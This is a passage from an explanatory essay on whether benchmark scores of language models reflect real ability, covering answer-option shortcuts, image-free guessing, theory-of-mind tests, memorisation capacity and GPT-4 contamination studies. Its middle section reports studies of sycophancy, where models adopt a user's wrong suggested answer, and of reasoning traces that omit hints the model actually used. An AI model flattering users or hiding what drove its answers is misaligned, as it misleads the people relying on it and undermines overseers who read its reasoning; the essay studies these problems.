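Researchers can also give a model only the cue. If it still answers correctly, the cue must be enough. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. All of them scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on a set of school science questions, where guessing among four options would give 25%.

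Some of this was a shortcut. In one item, the hidden question was which object best demonstrates a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly picked the engine because the other three belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model picked the glass bottle instead.

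More often, though, the written reasoning contained knowledge that the question was meant to test. The models eliminated options that were false in themselves, or tried to work out the question. When they tried to work out the question on the science set, their guess had the same meaning as the real one in 83% of the cases they answered correctly and 9% of those they answered wrongly. Balepur and colleagues therefore argue that success without the question isn't always a flaw. They have a point, because a student who can deduce the question from the options and then answer it knows some science. Success from the options alone also doesn't show that a model ignores the question when it has one. But it is poor evidence that the model can answer without being given the options.

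The models might also have remembered the questions. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, asked twelve models to rebuild medical exam questions from their answer options, and the two best rebuilt about a quarter of them. Multiple-choice accuracy was 7.4 percentage points higher on the questions a model could rebuild. Memory could explain this difference, but so could distinctive options or easier questions. Still, for every model, the largest group of questions was those it answered correctly but couldn't rebuild.

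Nananukul and Kejriwal also did something closer to what Pfungst did with the blinkers. They kept the questions and withheld the options, and mean accuracy dropped from 82.3% to 50.9%. Part of this drop has an innocent explanation. A model that knows 50.9% of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest should score 50.9 + 49.1/4, or about 63%, with the options in view. Guessing would therefore account for some 12 of the 31 points lost. The other 19 are the real help that the options gave, whether by jogging the model's memory, by letting it eliminate answers, or through cues in the wording. (Some exam questions are also hard to answer as intended without the options.)

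*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) compared 27 models on 15 benchmarks and concluded that multiple-choice scores remained a good guide only if the models did all their reasoning before they saw the options. Testers can therefore keep the multiple-choice format by withholding the options until the model has finished reasoning.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran an even simpler check on questions about images. They removed the images from six well-known benchmarks and gave the questions to four leading models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. They often described the missing images in confident detail, and these descriptions read much like their descriptions of real images.

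The ratio somewhat overstates the problem because it includes lucky guesses. On a test with four options, a model that scores 70% with the images would keep 36% of that score by guessing blindly, but luck can't explain most of what the models kept. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on the public questions of a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On the held-out part of the benchmark, it beat all the leading image models they compared and the radiologists' average score. It had learned patterns linking the questions to the answers, much as the invented network learned about "not".

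The wording of the control mattered, as the size of the blinkers did in Berlin. GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it that there was no image and asked it to guess than when they left the image out without saying so. Benchmark designers who use the first method to find questions that don't need an image will therefore miss some.

Newer tests can largely avoid the problem. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) asked 522 questions about photographs and videos, such as whether a car would fit between two others, and required written answers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% with the pictures and 6.6% without them. Hans's scores collapsed when he lost unintended cues, but this test removed the evidence a model is supposed to use, so the drop shows that the text alone can't explain most of the 53.6%. Some benchmark makers now plan to remove the image in one check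 and the question in another, as in *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which presents a benchmark of images with Polish text.

### When the model follows the asker

In all these cases the cue was in the test material, whereas Hans took his from the person asking. The closest parallel in language models is sycophancy, their tendency to agree with the user. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic measured it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). They asked chatbots questions with and without a remark such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", where X was wrong. The remark lowered accuracy by up to 27 percentage points, depending on the model. They also examined human judgements of the kind developers use in training, and found that people tended to prefer responses that matched their own views. Training on such judgements can reward a model for agreeing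 with the user, as von Osten's carrots rewarded Hans for watching his head.

Researchers can also check whether a chatbot's written reasoning mentions the cue. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models several worked examples in which the right answer was always option A, then asked a new question. The models chose A more often and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern.

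Anthropic repeated the experiment with reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). Its researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain option, or an answer hidden in the formatting data around the question. They selected the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, then read its chain of thought. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omission.

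A chain of thought can still be informative, although these results show that it can't be treated as a complete record of how a model got its answer. When Balepur and colleagues planted cues such as duplicated options, the models' written reasoning revealed them. The evaluation organisation METR argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the difficulty of the hint matters. If a hint states the answer, a model can use it without writing anything down. When METR's hints took several steps to decode, the models that used them nearly always wrote out the steps. A chain of thought may therefore be least reliable about the simplest cues, which are also the ones a tester most wants to catch. The 2025 percentages apply only to the models and kinds of hint tested, and newer models may do better or worse.

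Sycophancy probably explains little of the models' exam scores, since exam questions don't usually contain the examiner's opinion. It is a bigger problem in conversation. A doctor who asks "This is pneumonia, isn't it?" may get her own guess back with supporting reasons and mistake it for a second opinion. The remedy is the same as Pfungst's, which was to ask questions in a way that didn't reveal the expected answer, or to ask questions that nobody present could answer.

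### The dispute over theory of mind

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe or want, including when their beliefs are false. In a standard test, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. Children below about four tend to say that Sam thinks the bag contains popcorn, because they know it does.

In early 2023 Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, reported in *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models* that recent GPT models passed most tests of this kind. Tomer Ullman replied within weeks in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. When he made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would expect chocolate. That answer fit the original story, as one would expect from recall or template matching. In *Clever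 Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023), Natalie Shapira and colleagues compared models on several sets of such tests. The models did well on some sets and badly on others, and Shapira and colleagues concluded that the models had some ability but relied partly on shallow patterns.

Kosinski tightened his method in response to such criticism. In the version he published in 2024, each of 40 tasks came with matched stories in which the character's belief was true, for instance because the container was open, and with reversed copies of every story. A model had to get all eight versions right to get credit for a task. GPT-3.5 solved 20% of the tasks and GPT-4 solved 75%, about as many as six-year-olds do. This result answers the charge that GPT-4 always gave the answer from the familiar story, since it would then have failed the controls. It doesn't address Ullman's more general argument that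 we should judge a claimed ability by the odd cases and not by the average. But people fail some odd cases too. A reader who learns that a transparent bag has a false label may reasonably wonder why the writer mentioned the label.

The popcorn story and Ullman's variations have been on the web since 2023, so a current model that passes them proves little. New material is more informative. Guo and colleagues' benchmark includes a group of questions about people's intentions, beliefs and social roles, such as why a man in a video stops running after a bus. GPT-6 Astra answered 46.1% of these correctly, and people answered 89.1%. This group was the hardest of the benchmark's four for 21 of the 25 models tested. The gap between models and people may not be entirely about theory of mind, because the models first have to recognise what is happening in the picture. Guo and colleagues attributed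 53% of the failures across the whole benchmark to perception.

### What remains without the cue

Unlike Hans, recent language models usually keep part of their score when the cues are removed. Hans's accuracy fell from between 90 and 100% to 10% at most when nobody present knew the answer, so a single cue explained his whole performance. Language models have sometimes fallen that far, as BERT did when Niven and Kao balanced the word "not" across right and wrong answers. But the twelve models in the medical study still wrote an acceptable answer to half the questions when they had no options to choose from, and guessing would almost never have produced one.

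The score that remains after the answer options are removed doesn't necessarily reflect reasoning, because the model can still use a memorised medical fact or a cue in the wording of the question. But that score can't come from the cue that the tester removed, so it is a better measure of whether the model can do the task than either the original score or the size of the drop. A model that uses shortcuts may also be able to do the task, and only the claim about its ability depends on the remaining score.

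Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute (not the Margaret Mitchell of the parrot paper), thinks AI researchers should borrow more methods from psychologists who study babies and animals. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she calls AI an "alien intelligence" and argues that the field lacks adequate ways to measure it. Babies and animals are alien in a similar sense because they can't explain how they solved a problem, so psychologists have had to learn to judge them by behaviour alone. Mitchell uses Clever Hans as one of her cautionary tales.

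A well-known experiment with babies shows the value of a good control. Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported in 2007 that infants who had watched a wooden figure struggle up a hill preferred a figure that helped it up over one that pushed it down. This looked like an early moral sense. Damian Scarf and colleagues noticed that the climber also bounced at the top, and in 2012 they made it bounce at the bottom instead. The infants now tended to choose the figure that had pushed it down. Hamlin's group disputed the result, but the two sides were now arguing about particular features of the display, which further experiments could vary.

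Controls can also support a claim. The owners of Rico, a border collie, said he knew the names of more than 200 objects. Juliane Kaminski and colleagues put the objects in one room while Rico and his owner waited in another, so nobody could direct him to the right one with a glance. He fetched 37 of 40 correctly.

Pacchiardi and colleagues make a related complaint about AI research. People who test animals often wear opaque goggles or play recorded commands, and medical trials hide from doctors which patients get the drug. Researchers have seldom varied and balanced the questions in AI benchmarks with similar care, although this would be much easier, since a program can take thousands of versions of a test without getting tired or learning from earlier ones. Unlike with horses or babies, the experiment and its right answers may also have been in a language model's training text, and hiding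 the asker's expectations doesn't solve that problem.

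## How much text a model can store

A language model can repeat a test answer from its training text only if its parameters stored that answer during training. How likely this is depends on how much the model can store and which texts it keeps. Researchers have measured both, but they define memorising in different ways, and the choice of definition matters for test answers.

### Two definitions of memorisation

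Verbatim memorisation means that a model can reproduce a passage word for word. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) tested for it by giving a model the first part of passages from its training text and checking whether its most probable continuation matched the rest. If the training text contains "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model completes "My phone number is" with those digits, it has memorised the number. In the experiments, the continuation had to match for 50 tokens, about 25 words of the data used.

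A model can complete a passage correctly without having memorised it, because some text is easy to predict. Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on a different collection of text. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the passages, mostly number sequences, repetitions and common phrases. A similarly sized model trained on the passages completed 40%.

For test answers, the verbatim definition misses some that a model has memorised and counts some that it has worked out. The answer to a multiple-choice question may be a single letter, which a model can store without being able to recite 50 tokens of text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) note in *How much do language models memorize?* that a model may produce all 31 digits of 2<sup>100</sup> by multiplying, even if they were in its training text.

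Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues proposed a definition that avoids both errors. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, compare models that trained on an item with models that didn't:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\,[M(A(S), x)] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\,[M(A(S'), x)]$$

Here $x$ is the item, $S$ is a random part of the training data that includes it, and $S'$ is a random part that leaves it out. $A(S)$ is the model that results from training on $S$, $M$ measures how well that model does on $x$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many such samples and training runs. Counterfactual memorisation is the average performance on an item when it was in the training set minus the average performance when it was not.

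Suppose, to use invented numbers, that models trained with the baker problem solve it 97% of the time and models trained without it solve it 95% of the time. The score is the difference, 0.02, so models hardly need to have seen the problem to solve it. If the figures for an olympiad problem are 90% and 5%, the score is 0.85, and most of the success depends on having seen it. Sceptics claim that exam results depend on the training text in this way, and that the model would have failed if the questions had not been in it. The definition also works for one-letter answers and for answers in new words.

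To estimate the scores, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of a collection of documents. About 100 models were therefore trained on any given document, and about 300 were not. They measured the share of tokens that each model predicted correctly. In a collection of news articles, an announcement in capital letters scored 0.65. A formulaic report on stock options scored only 0.04, because the collection contained many reports like it.

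The stock report's low score illustrates a problem that also affects test questions. If a question appears many times in the training data, removing one copy changes little, so the question could get a low score even though every model had memorised it. A fair comparison would have to leave out all copies and near-copies. It would also require training the model many times, which nobody does with a model that costs millions of dollars to train. For a leading model, researchers can therefore observe only the first half of the formula and must estimate the second half from problems that are new to the model.

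### What makes a passage stick

Carlini and colleagues found three factors that affect whether a model can reproduce a passage. They tested a family of models with up to 6 billion parameters and could check the output against the full training text.

The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training text, and reproduction became steadily more likely with each doubling of the number of copies. A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of the sample that a model reproduced by 19 percentage points. Models also reproduced more of the sample when given longer prompts. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65% after one of 450. These percentages are high because the sample deliberately included many repeated passages. The estimated share of the whole training text that the largest model could reproduce was at least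 1%.

These models are old, but later experiments have also found effects of repetition and size. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) found that a model with 1 billion parameters needed about 64 exposures to a passage before it could reproduce much of it, and that larger models needed fewer.

A well-known benchmark is a good candidate for memorisation on all three counts. People copy its questions to many websites, and developers test their largest models on it. An exam question is also close to an ideal prompt for recall, since it repeats the stored passage up to the answer.

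### Measuring capacity with random strings

Ordinary text is poorly suited to measuring how much a model can store, because a model can predict much of a new English sentence from what it has learned about English. Morris and colleagues therefore trained small models on random strings. One random string doesn't help to predict another, so a model can do better than guessing only by storing the strings.

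Each string was 64 tokens long, and each token was a random choice from 2,048. It takes $\log_2 2048 = 11$ bits to specify one such token and 704 bits to specify a string. After training, the model gives the string some probability $p(x)$, and someone who has the model needs only $-\log_2 p(x)$ further bits to specify it. The difference is what the model has stored:

$$\text{stored bits} = 704 - (-\log_2 p(x)) = 704 + \log_2 p(x)$$

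A model that gives the whole string a probability of 1 has stored all 704 bits, and one that gives it a probability of $2^{-304}$ has stored 400.

Morris and colleagues added this up over all the strings and repeated the experiment with larger and larger sets. The models stored small sets completely. As the sets grew, the total rose until it reached a limit. For a model with 6.86 million parameters, the limit was about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 strings. The limit grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

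This is a lower bound, since a better training method might store more. Recording each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits, so most of the extra precision wasn't used for storage. Other experiments have given lower figures. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports 2.9 bits per parameter for a small model that learned arbitrary pairings of numbers, and cites an earlier estimate of about 2. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used Morris and colleagues' method with random labels and got about 0.78. Capacity evidently depends on the model and on what it has to store, so 3.6 is better read as a generous estimate than as a constant.

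### Why a model can't have stored everything

Consider a model with 70 billion parameters. At 3.6 bits each, its capacity is

$$\frac{70 \times 10^9 \times 3.6}{8} \approx 31.5 \times 10^9 \text{ bytes}$$

or 31.5 gigabytes. Suppose its developers train it on 15 trillion tokens, the amount that Morris and colleagues give for a recent model. At about 4 bytes per token that is 60 terabytes of raw text, roughly 1,900 times the capacity. The model has about one bit for every 60 tokens it reads.

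The comparison is a little unfair, because text is repetitive and compresses well. But even if the text shrank to a tenth of its size, the model could hold only about 0.5% of it. The estimate of 3.6 bits may not apply to a 70-billion-parameter model, because the random-string models had at most 20 million parameters, 3,500 times fewer. However, the conclusion doesn't depend much on that estimate. A 16-bit parameter can't hold more than 16 bits, so the model can hold at most 140 gigabytes, still far less than the compressed text. Filling all of that with text would leave no room for grammar or anything else the model has learned.

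Morris and colleagues also trained models on deduplicated web text. With small training sets, the models could complete many of the passages they had trained on. With large enough sets, they completed training passages about as often as passages they had never seen, so their remaining successes came from predicting well rather than from having stored those passages. The models began to learn general patterns when the data outgrew their capacity. These results cover only text that occurs once, though. A model with room for only a small part of its training text could still use that room to store the passages that occur most often.

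### Some books, almost whole

Models memorise books unevenly. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used 200 books to test 14 models whose parameters are public. They went through each book in small steps. At each step they gave the model 50 tokens of the text and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50. If this was at least 0.1%, they counted the passage as memorised.

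That threshold is higher than it sounds, because a model is very unlikely to reproduce 50 tokens exactly by luck. Even a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce the passage only 0.5% of the time. As a control, Cooper and colleagues ran the procedure on books published after the models' training cut-off. In the novel *Great Big Beautiful Life*, no passage had a probability of even one in a quadrillion, apart from the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

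The models had memorised very little of most books. But the largest Llama 3.1 model tested, with 70 billion parameters, had memorised nearly all of George Orwell's *1984* and of the first Harry Potter book. The next table shows the share of two books that each model could reproduce, in pieces, with a probability of at least 1% or at least 50%. All three models were trained on a collection that contained both books.

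| Model | *Harry Potter*, at least 1% | *Harry Potter*, at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*, at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At the 0.1% threshold, the figure for Llama 3.1 70B and *Harry Potter* rises to about 96%. The model could reproduce nearly all of the 304-page book from its first few words. Such cases are easy to miss in averages, because the same model had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in a random sample from the collection of almost 200,000 books.

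Popularity probably explains much of this, because fans and reviewers quote *Harry Potter* all over the web. Cooper and colleagues confirmed that the most memorised passages of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* were famous quotations that appear many times online. Training choices also matter. Newer Llama models usually memorised more than older ones of similar size, and other companies' models memorised less of the same books.

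Researchers have also recovered long passages of books from commercial models, as the journalist Alex Reisner reports in *Kriza pomnjenja umetne inteligence*, the Slovenian version of an article for *The Atlantic*. He concludes that AI stores information and retrieves it later, rather than absorbing it as a human mind does. This fairly describes what Llama 3.1 does with *1984*, but the arithmetic above, and all the books the same model had trained on and could barely quote, count against it as a general account of how models answer questions. "Stored" is also a loose word, since the parameters don't contain the book as a file. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, describe the parameters as holding statistical relationships, which for some works are strong enough for the model to produce the text.

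A popular test is small by comparison. A thousand problems with answers, at about a thousand characters each, come to a megabyte, which is about a thirty-thousandth of the 31.5 gigabytes and two or three times the length of the first Harry Potter book. If the questions are multiple-choice with four options, each answer takes two bits and the whole key takes 250 bytes, though the model also needs space to recognise each question. Limited capacity therefore doesn't rule out that a model has memorised a particular benchmark. Whether it has done so depends on how many copies of the questions were in its training text.

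### Block's machine

The strongest form of the memorisation charge is that the model is a lookup table like Blockhead. Block described this machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* to argue that a machine could give sensible replies to whatever anyone types without being intelligent.

Block asks the reader to imagine every conversation that two people could type in an hour. A large team of programmers picks out those in which the second party's replies are sensible, perhaps the ones his Aunt Bertha would give, and stores them in a machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds all the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and prints its second sentence. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

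The machine would give sensible replies for an hour on any topic, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of its programmers thought of it. Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Anyone watching only one board would think he was a genius.

Block concludes that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, so good behaviour alone is never enough. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, accepts that the machine isn't intelligent but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. The memorisation charge needs only the narrower point that it is logically possible for a machine to answer all of a tester's questions correctly just by looking up the answers.

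Logic is not the only constraint, though. Block takes up the objection that the table would be far too big. There are perhaps $10^{30}$ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and he supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that $10^{15}$ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which makes

$$(10^{15})^{100} = 10^{1500}$$

possible conversations, many more than there are particles in the universe. Block also describes a more economical version in the form of a tree, with one stored reply to each thing the person might say. If the person contributes half the sentences, that still leaves about $10^{750}$ branches. The 70-billion-parameter model, with room for about $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ bits, couldn't spare a single bit for each possible opening remark.

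Block replies that his argument needs the machine only to be conceivable, not buildable. This is a good reply if the aim is to define intelligence. But the size of the table is useful evidence about what an actual chatbot is doing, because a system that can answer far more questions than it could store answers to must be doing something besides looking them up. For example, the products of all pairs of six-digit numbers would take up about 2 terabytes. If a model too small to store them all reliably multiplied random pairs of such numbers, it would have to be calculating, though the calculation could follow a familiar template.

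The size of the full table doesn't rule out a partial one. Block himself suggests a hybrid, with a small number of stored conversations and a set of tricks for everything else. The tricks would be like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which answered any sentence containing the word "father" with a stock remark about fathers. Such a machine wouldn't always reply well, but people don't either, because they misread questions and get bored.

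A partial table can cover an exam much more easily than a conversation. A published benchmark has fixed questions, so a table that covers all of them needs a thousand entries rather than $10^{1500}$. If a model looked up answers only to the famous questions, its total score wouldn't show how many it had looked up.

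## Did GPT-4 memorise the answers to its tests?

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released in March 2023, gave many exam results but few details of the model. GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version of the bar exam, which American lawyers must pass to practise. OpenAI estimated that this was better than about 90% of test-takers, compared with about 10% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 also did well on the LSAT, the law school entrance test, but its rating on Codeforces, a programming contest website, was in the bottom 5%.

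GPT-4's scores started the public argument about memorised test answers, and researchers have examined them closely. But GPT-4 is long out of date, and later models do far better on new contest problems, so conclusions about its scores don't apply to those models.

### How OpenAI looked for leaked questions

In *GPT-4*, the page that announced the model, OpenAI says it used the most recent public tests or bought 2022–2023 editions of practice exams. It also says that it did no specific training for the exams and that a minority of the problems had been in the training data.

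To find that minority, OpenAI removed everything except letters and digits from the exam questions and the training text. It then picked three random stretches of 50 characters from each question and searched the training text for them. If any of the three turned up, OpenAI counted the question as contaminated and recalculated the exam score without it.

A change of names is enough to escape this check. Suppose an exam contains this question:

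> Maria drives from Leeds to York at 60 km/h and returns at 40 km/h. What is her average speed for the whole trip?

And suppose that a website in the training text has this one, with its answer:

> Omar drives from Lyon to Nice at 60 km/h and returns at 40 km/h. What is his average speed for the whole trip? 48 km/h.

The answer to both questions is 48, so a model that had stored the second could answer the first from memory. But once the spaces and symbols are removed, the longest stretch they share is "at60kmhandreturnsat40kmhWhatish", which has only 31 characters, so no 50-character stretch could match. Changing a single number can have the same effect. Maria's question has 86 characters without its spaces and symbols, so every 50-character stretch of it includes the "40" near the middle. If the website's version had 30 there, the check would miss it. A model that had stored that version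 would have the wrong answer for Maria's question, but it could still use the stored method to work out the right one.

The check can also miss exact copies of part of a question. If 200 characters of a 1,000-character question are on the web, 151 of the 951 possible stretches lie inside the copied part, and the chance that all three random picks miss it is

$$\left(\frac{800}{951}\right)^3 \approx 0.60$$

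The check can also produce false positives. OpenAI compared only the questions, not the answers, so a reading passage that appears on the web without its exam questions could count as a match even though it gave the model no help.

OpenAI's report admitted that small differences in wording could hide a match. Critics thought the problem was more serious than that. *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* describes several pitfalls in the method and disputes some of OpenAI's conclusions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, called the check "superficial and sloppy" in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023). They suggested measuring how close two questions are in meaning, though they conceded that nobody can say objectively how similar is too similar. (Researchers have since developed other ways to detect leaks.)

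### Ten out of ten, then none

The best-known evidence for memorisation came within days of GPT-4's release, when the programmer Horace He gave it some of the easiest problems on Codeforces. It solved all 10 from before 2021 and none of the 10 recent ones. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, apart from a small amount of later text.

Luck is not a plausible explanation, even with a sample of only twenty problems. If the two groups had been equally hard, the chance of all ten successes falling among the old problems would have been 1 in 184,756. However, the recent problems could differ from the old ones in more than their date, so the groups might not have been equally hard.

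Narayanan and Kapoor tried easy problems from different parts of 2021 and found that GPT-4 could regularly solve those from before 5 September, but none from after 12 September. They didn't report how many problems they tried, so this is more of a spot check than an experiment. But a difference in difficulty is a less likely explanation for their result than for He's, because a contest site is unlikely to have made its easy problems much harder within a week.

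They also gave GPT-4 the title of a Codeforces problem, and it replied with a link to the exact contest where the problem had appeared, though the round number was off by one. GPT-4 had no internet access, so it must have learned the connection during training. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as definite proof that it had memorised problems. It does prove that GPT-4 had memorised something about the problem, but it could have remembered the source without remembering the solution. The sudden change in September 2021 is better evidence of whether it had memorised solutions.

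### The cut-off as a natural experiment

Roberts, Thakur and colleagues (2023), in *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time*, turned these spot checks into a large study. Economists use the term natural experiment for an unplanned event that divides people into groups much as an experimenter would. A training cut-off divides test problems in this way. The model's training data probably includes problems published before the cut-off and probably doesn't include those published after it, and the people who wrote the problems weren't thinking about the cut-off.

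Roberts and colleagues collected about 8,100 Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023, each with test cases (inputs paired with correct outputs). GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each wrote one program per problem. A program's pass rate is the share of test cases it gets right. If the models relied on memory, they should do better on old problems that appear more often on the web. Nobody outside OpenAI could count appearances in the training text, so the researchers counted how often each problem's title or number appeared on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. They call this count GitHub presence.

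They then fitted a logistic regression to the problems on each side of the cut-off:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{difficulty} + \beta_2 \cdot \log(\text{GitHub presence})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the program passes a test case, and $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of a pass. The results are odds ratios. The odds ratio for GitHub presence is $e^{\beta_2}$, the factor by which the odds change when the logarithm of the count rises by one and the difficulty stays the same. A ratio of 1 means GitHub presence makes no difference.

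The next table gives the Codeforces results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The pass rates come from a revised version of the paper, *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*

| | Before the cut-off (6,738 problems) | After the cut-off (1,378 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, pass rate | 37% | 16% |
| GPT-4, odds ratio for GitHub presence | 1.045 (1.039–1.051) | 1.000 (0.986–1.014) |
| GPT-3.5, pass rate | 27% | 13% |
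| GPT-3.5, odds ratio for GitHub presence | 1.025 (1.019–1.031) | 1.014 (0.998–1.030) |

For GPT-4, GitHub presence was associated with success only on problems from before the cut-off, as one would expect if the model had memorised answers. This also counts against the explanation that GitHub users just prefer easy problems, because that preference should have produced the same association among newer problems. The evidence for memorisation is weaker for GPT-3.5, because the intervals for older and newer problems overlap.

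An odds ratio of 1.045 is small, though. It would raise a pass rate of 37% (odds of about 0.59) to about 38% (odds of about 0.61). If the logarithm is the natural one, that increase corresponds to 2.7 times as many mentions, and even a thousand times as many would raise the pass rate only to about 44%. GitHub presence is also probably a poor measure of what GPT-4 had read, since Codeforces publishes competitors' solutions after each contest, and a problem can be widely available there without appearing on GitHub. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow as well, because the regression treats every test case as a separate trial, but one bad mistake in a program may make it fail hundreds of them.

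One result doesn't fit the memorisation account. Roberts and colleagues also gave the models a problem's number and asked for its title. If more copies make a problem easier to remember, the models should have done better on problems mentioned more often on GitHub, but they didn't.

The drop from 37% to 16% therefore matters more than the odds ratios. It also gives a rough estimate of counterfactual memorisation, because the newer problems can stand in for old ones that GPT-4 hadn't been trained on. If the old and new problems were equally hard, exposure added about 21 percentage points, and GPT-4 would have solved about 16% of the old problems without it. On this estimate, memory accounts for more than half of its success on the old problems.

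#### Project Euler

Roberts and colleagues repeated the study with Project Euler, a collection of hard mathematical puzzles whose answers are usually single numbers. The site publishes no official solutions, but other people post the answers on GitHub. The association between a puzzle's presence on GitHub and a model's success in solving it was much stronger here, with an odds ratio of 1.478 for GPT-4 on puzzles published before the cut-off. Neither model solved any of the 73 puzzles published after the cut-off.

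GPT-4's correct answers to the older puzzles are stronger evidence of memorisation than its score of zero on the newer ones. The recommended way to solve a Project Euler puzzle is to write a program, and the calculation is often far too long to do by hand. Roberts and colleagues asked the models for only the final number. A person without a computer would also fail most of the newer puzzles, so GPT-4's failures on them are unsurprising. But apart from the easy puzzles, it is hard to explain how GPT-4 got older ones right unless it recalled the answers.

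The regression is uninformative for the newer puzzles. The model solved none of them, so there was no variation in success for GitHub presence to predict. The odds ratio is exactly 1, with a confidence interval that extends to infinity.

### Were the newer problems just harder?

The estimate of 21 points depends on the old and new problems being equally hard. Roberts and colleagues sorted the Codeforces problems into four bands of difficulty and compared each band's share before and after the cut-off. They found no significant difference (p = 0.995) using a chi-squared test, which checks whether two distributions differ by more than chance would explain.

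This test was much too lenient because Roberts and colleagues calculated the chi-squared statistic from the share of problems in each band instead of the number. The statistic should grow with the number of problems, because a difference that could easily be luck among 20 problems is unlikely to be luck among 1,000. Theirs was only 0.073. Multiplied by the 1,378 newer problems, it would be about 100, and with four bands anything above 8 is conventionally significant. The mix of difficulties had therefore changed, though moderately. The change was about as large as if two of the bands had shrunk from 25% of the problems to 18% and the other two had grown from 25% to 32%.

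This doesn't overturn the main result, because the regression already adjusts for difficulty. In *Competition-Level Problems are Effective LLM Evaluators* (2023), Yiming Huang and colleagues also reported that GPT-4's performance on Codeforces dropped sharply after September 2021 at all levels of difficulty and for all types of problem. A shift towards harder problems would change only the number of problems at each level, so it can't produce a decline within every level.

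The difficulty ratings reflect how well contestants did at the time, so if contestants have improved, a problem from 2022 may be harder than one from 2012 with the same rating. The style of problems may also have changed. But such changes should be gradual, and the decline came suddenly at the cut-off. The comparison between early and late September 2021 is therefore valuable despite its small size. A study comparing many problems from just before and just after the cut-off would be more convincing than one that goes back to 2010.

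Training cut-offs are also not strict. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included a little text from after September 2021, which may have contained some of the "new" problems. This doesn't weaken the Codeforces result, because seeing the newer problems in training would have helped GPT-4 solve them and made the drop in its performance look smaller. But it is a reason for doubt when a model succeeds on new problems, since it may have seen them in training.

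GPT-4's failures on new problems also don't show that it solved every old one by recall. Its pass rate on problems from after the cut-off was still 16%, and the rate was higher on easier problems, as a human programmer's would be. Roberts and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT-4 didn't rely only on memory. A student who has seen the answers to last year's exam may do badly on this year's but still have been able to solve some of last year's questions unaided.

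### Successes that recall doesn't explain

Some of the evidence against memorisation comes from OpenAI's own check for test questions that had leaked into GPT-4's training data. The check flagged 39% of the LSAT questions, and when OpenAI removed them, GPT-4's estimated score rose from 163 to 169. If GPT-4 had been reciting stored answers to those questions, removing them should have lowered its score.

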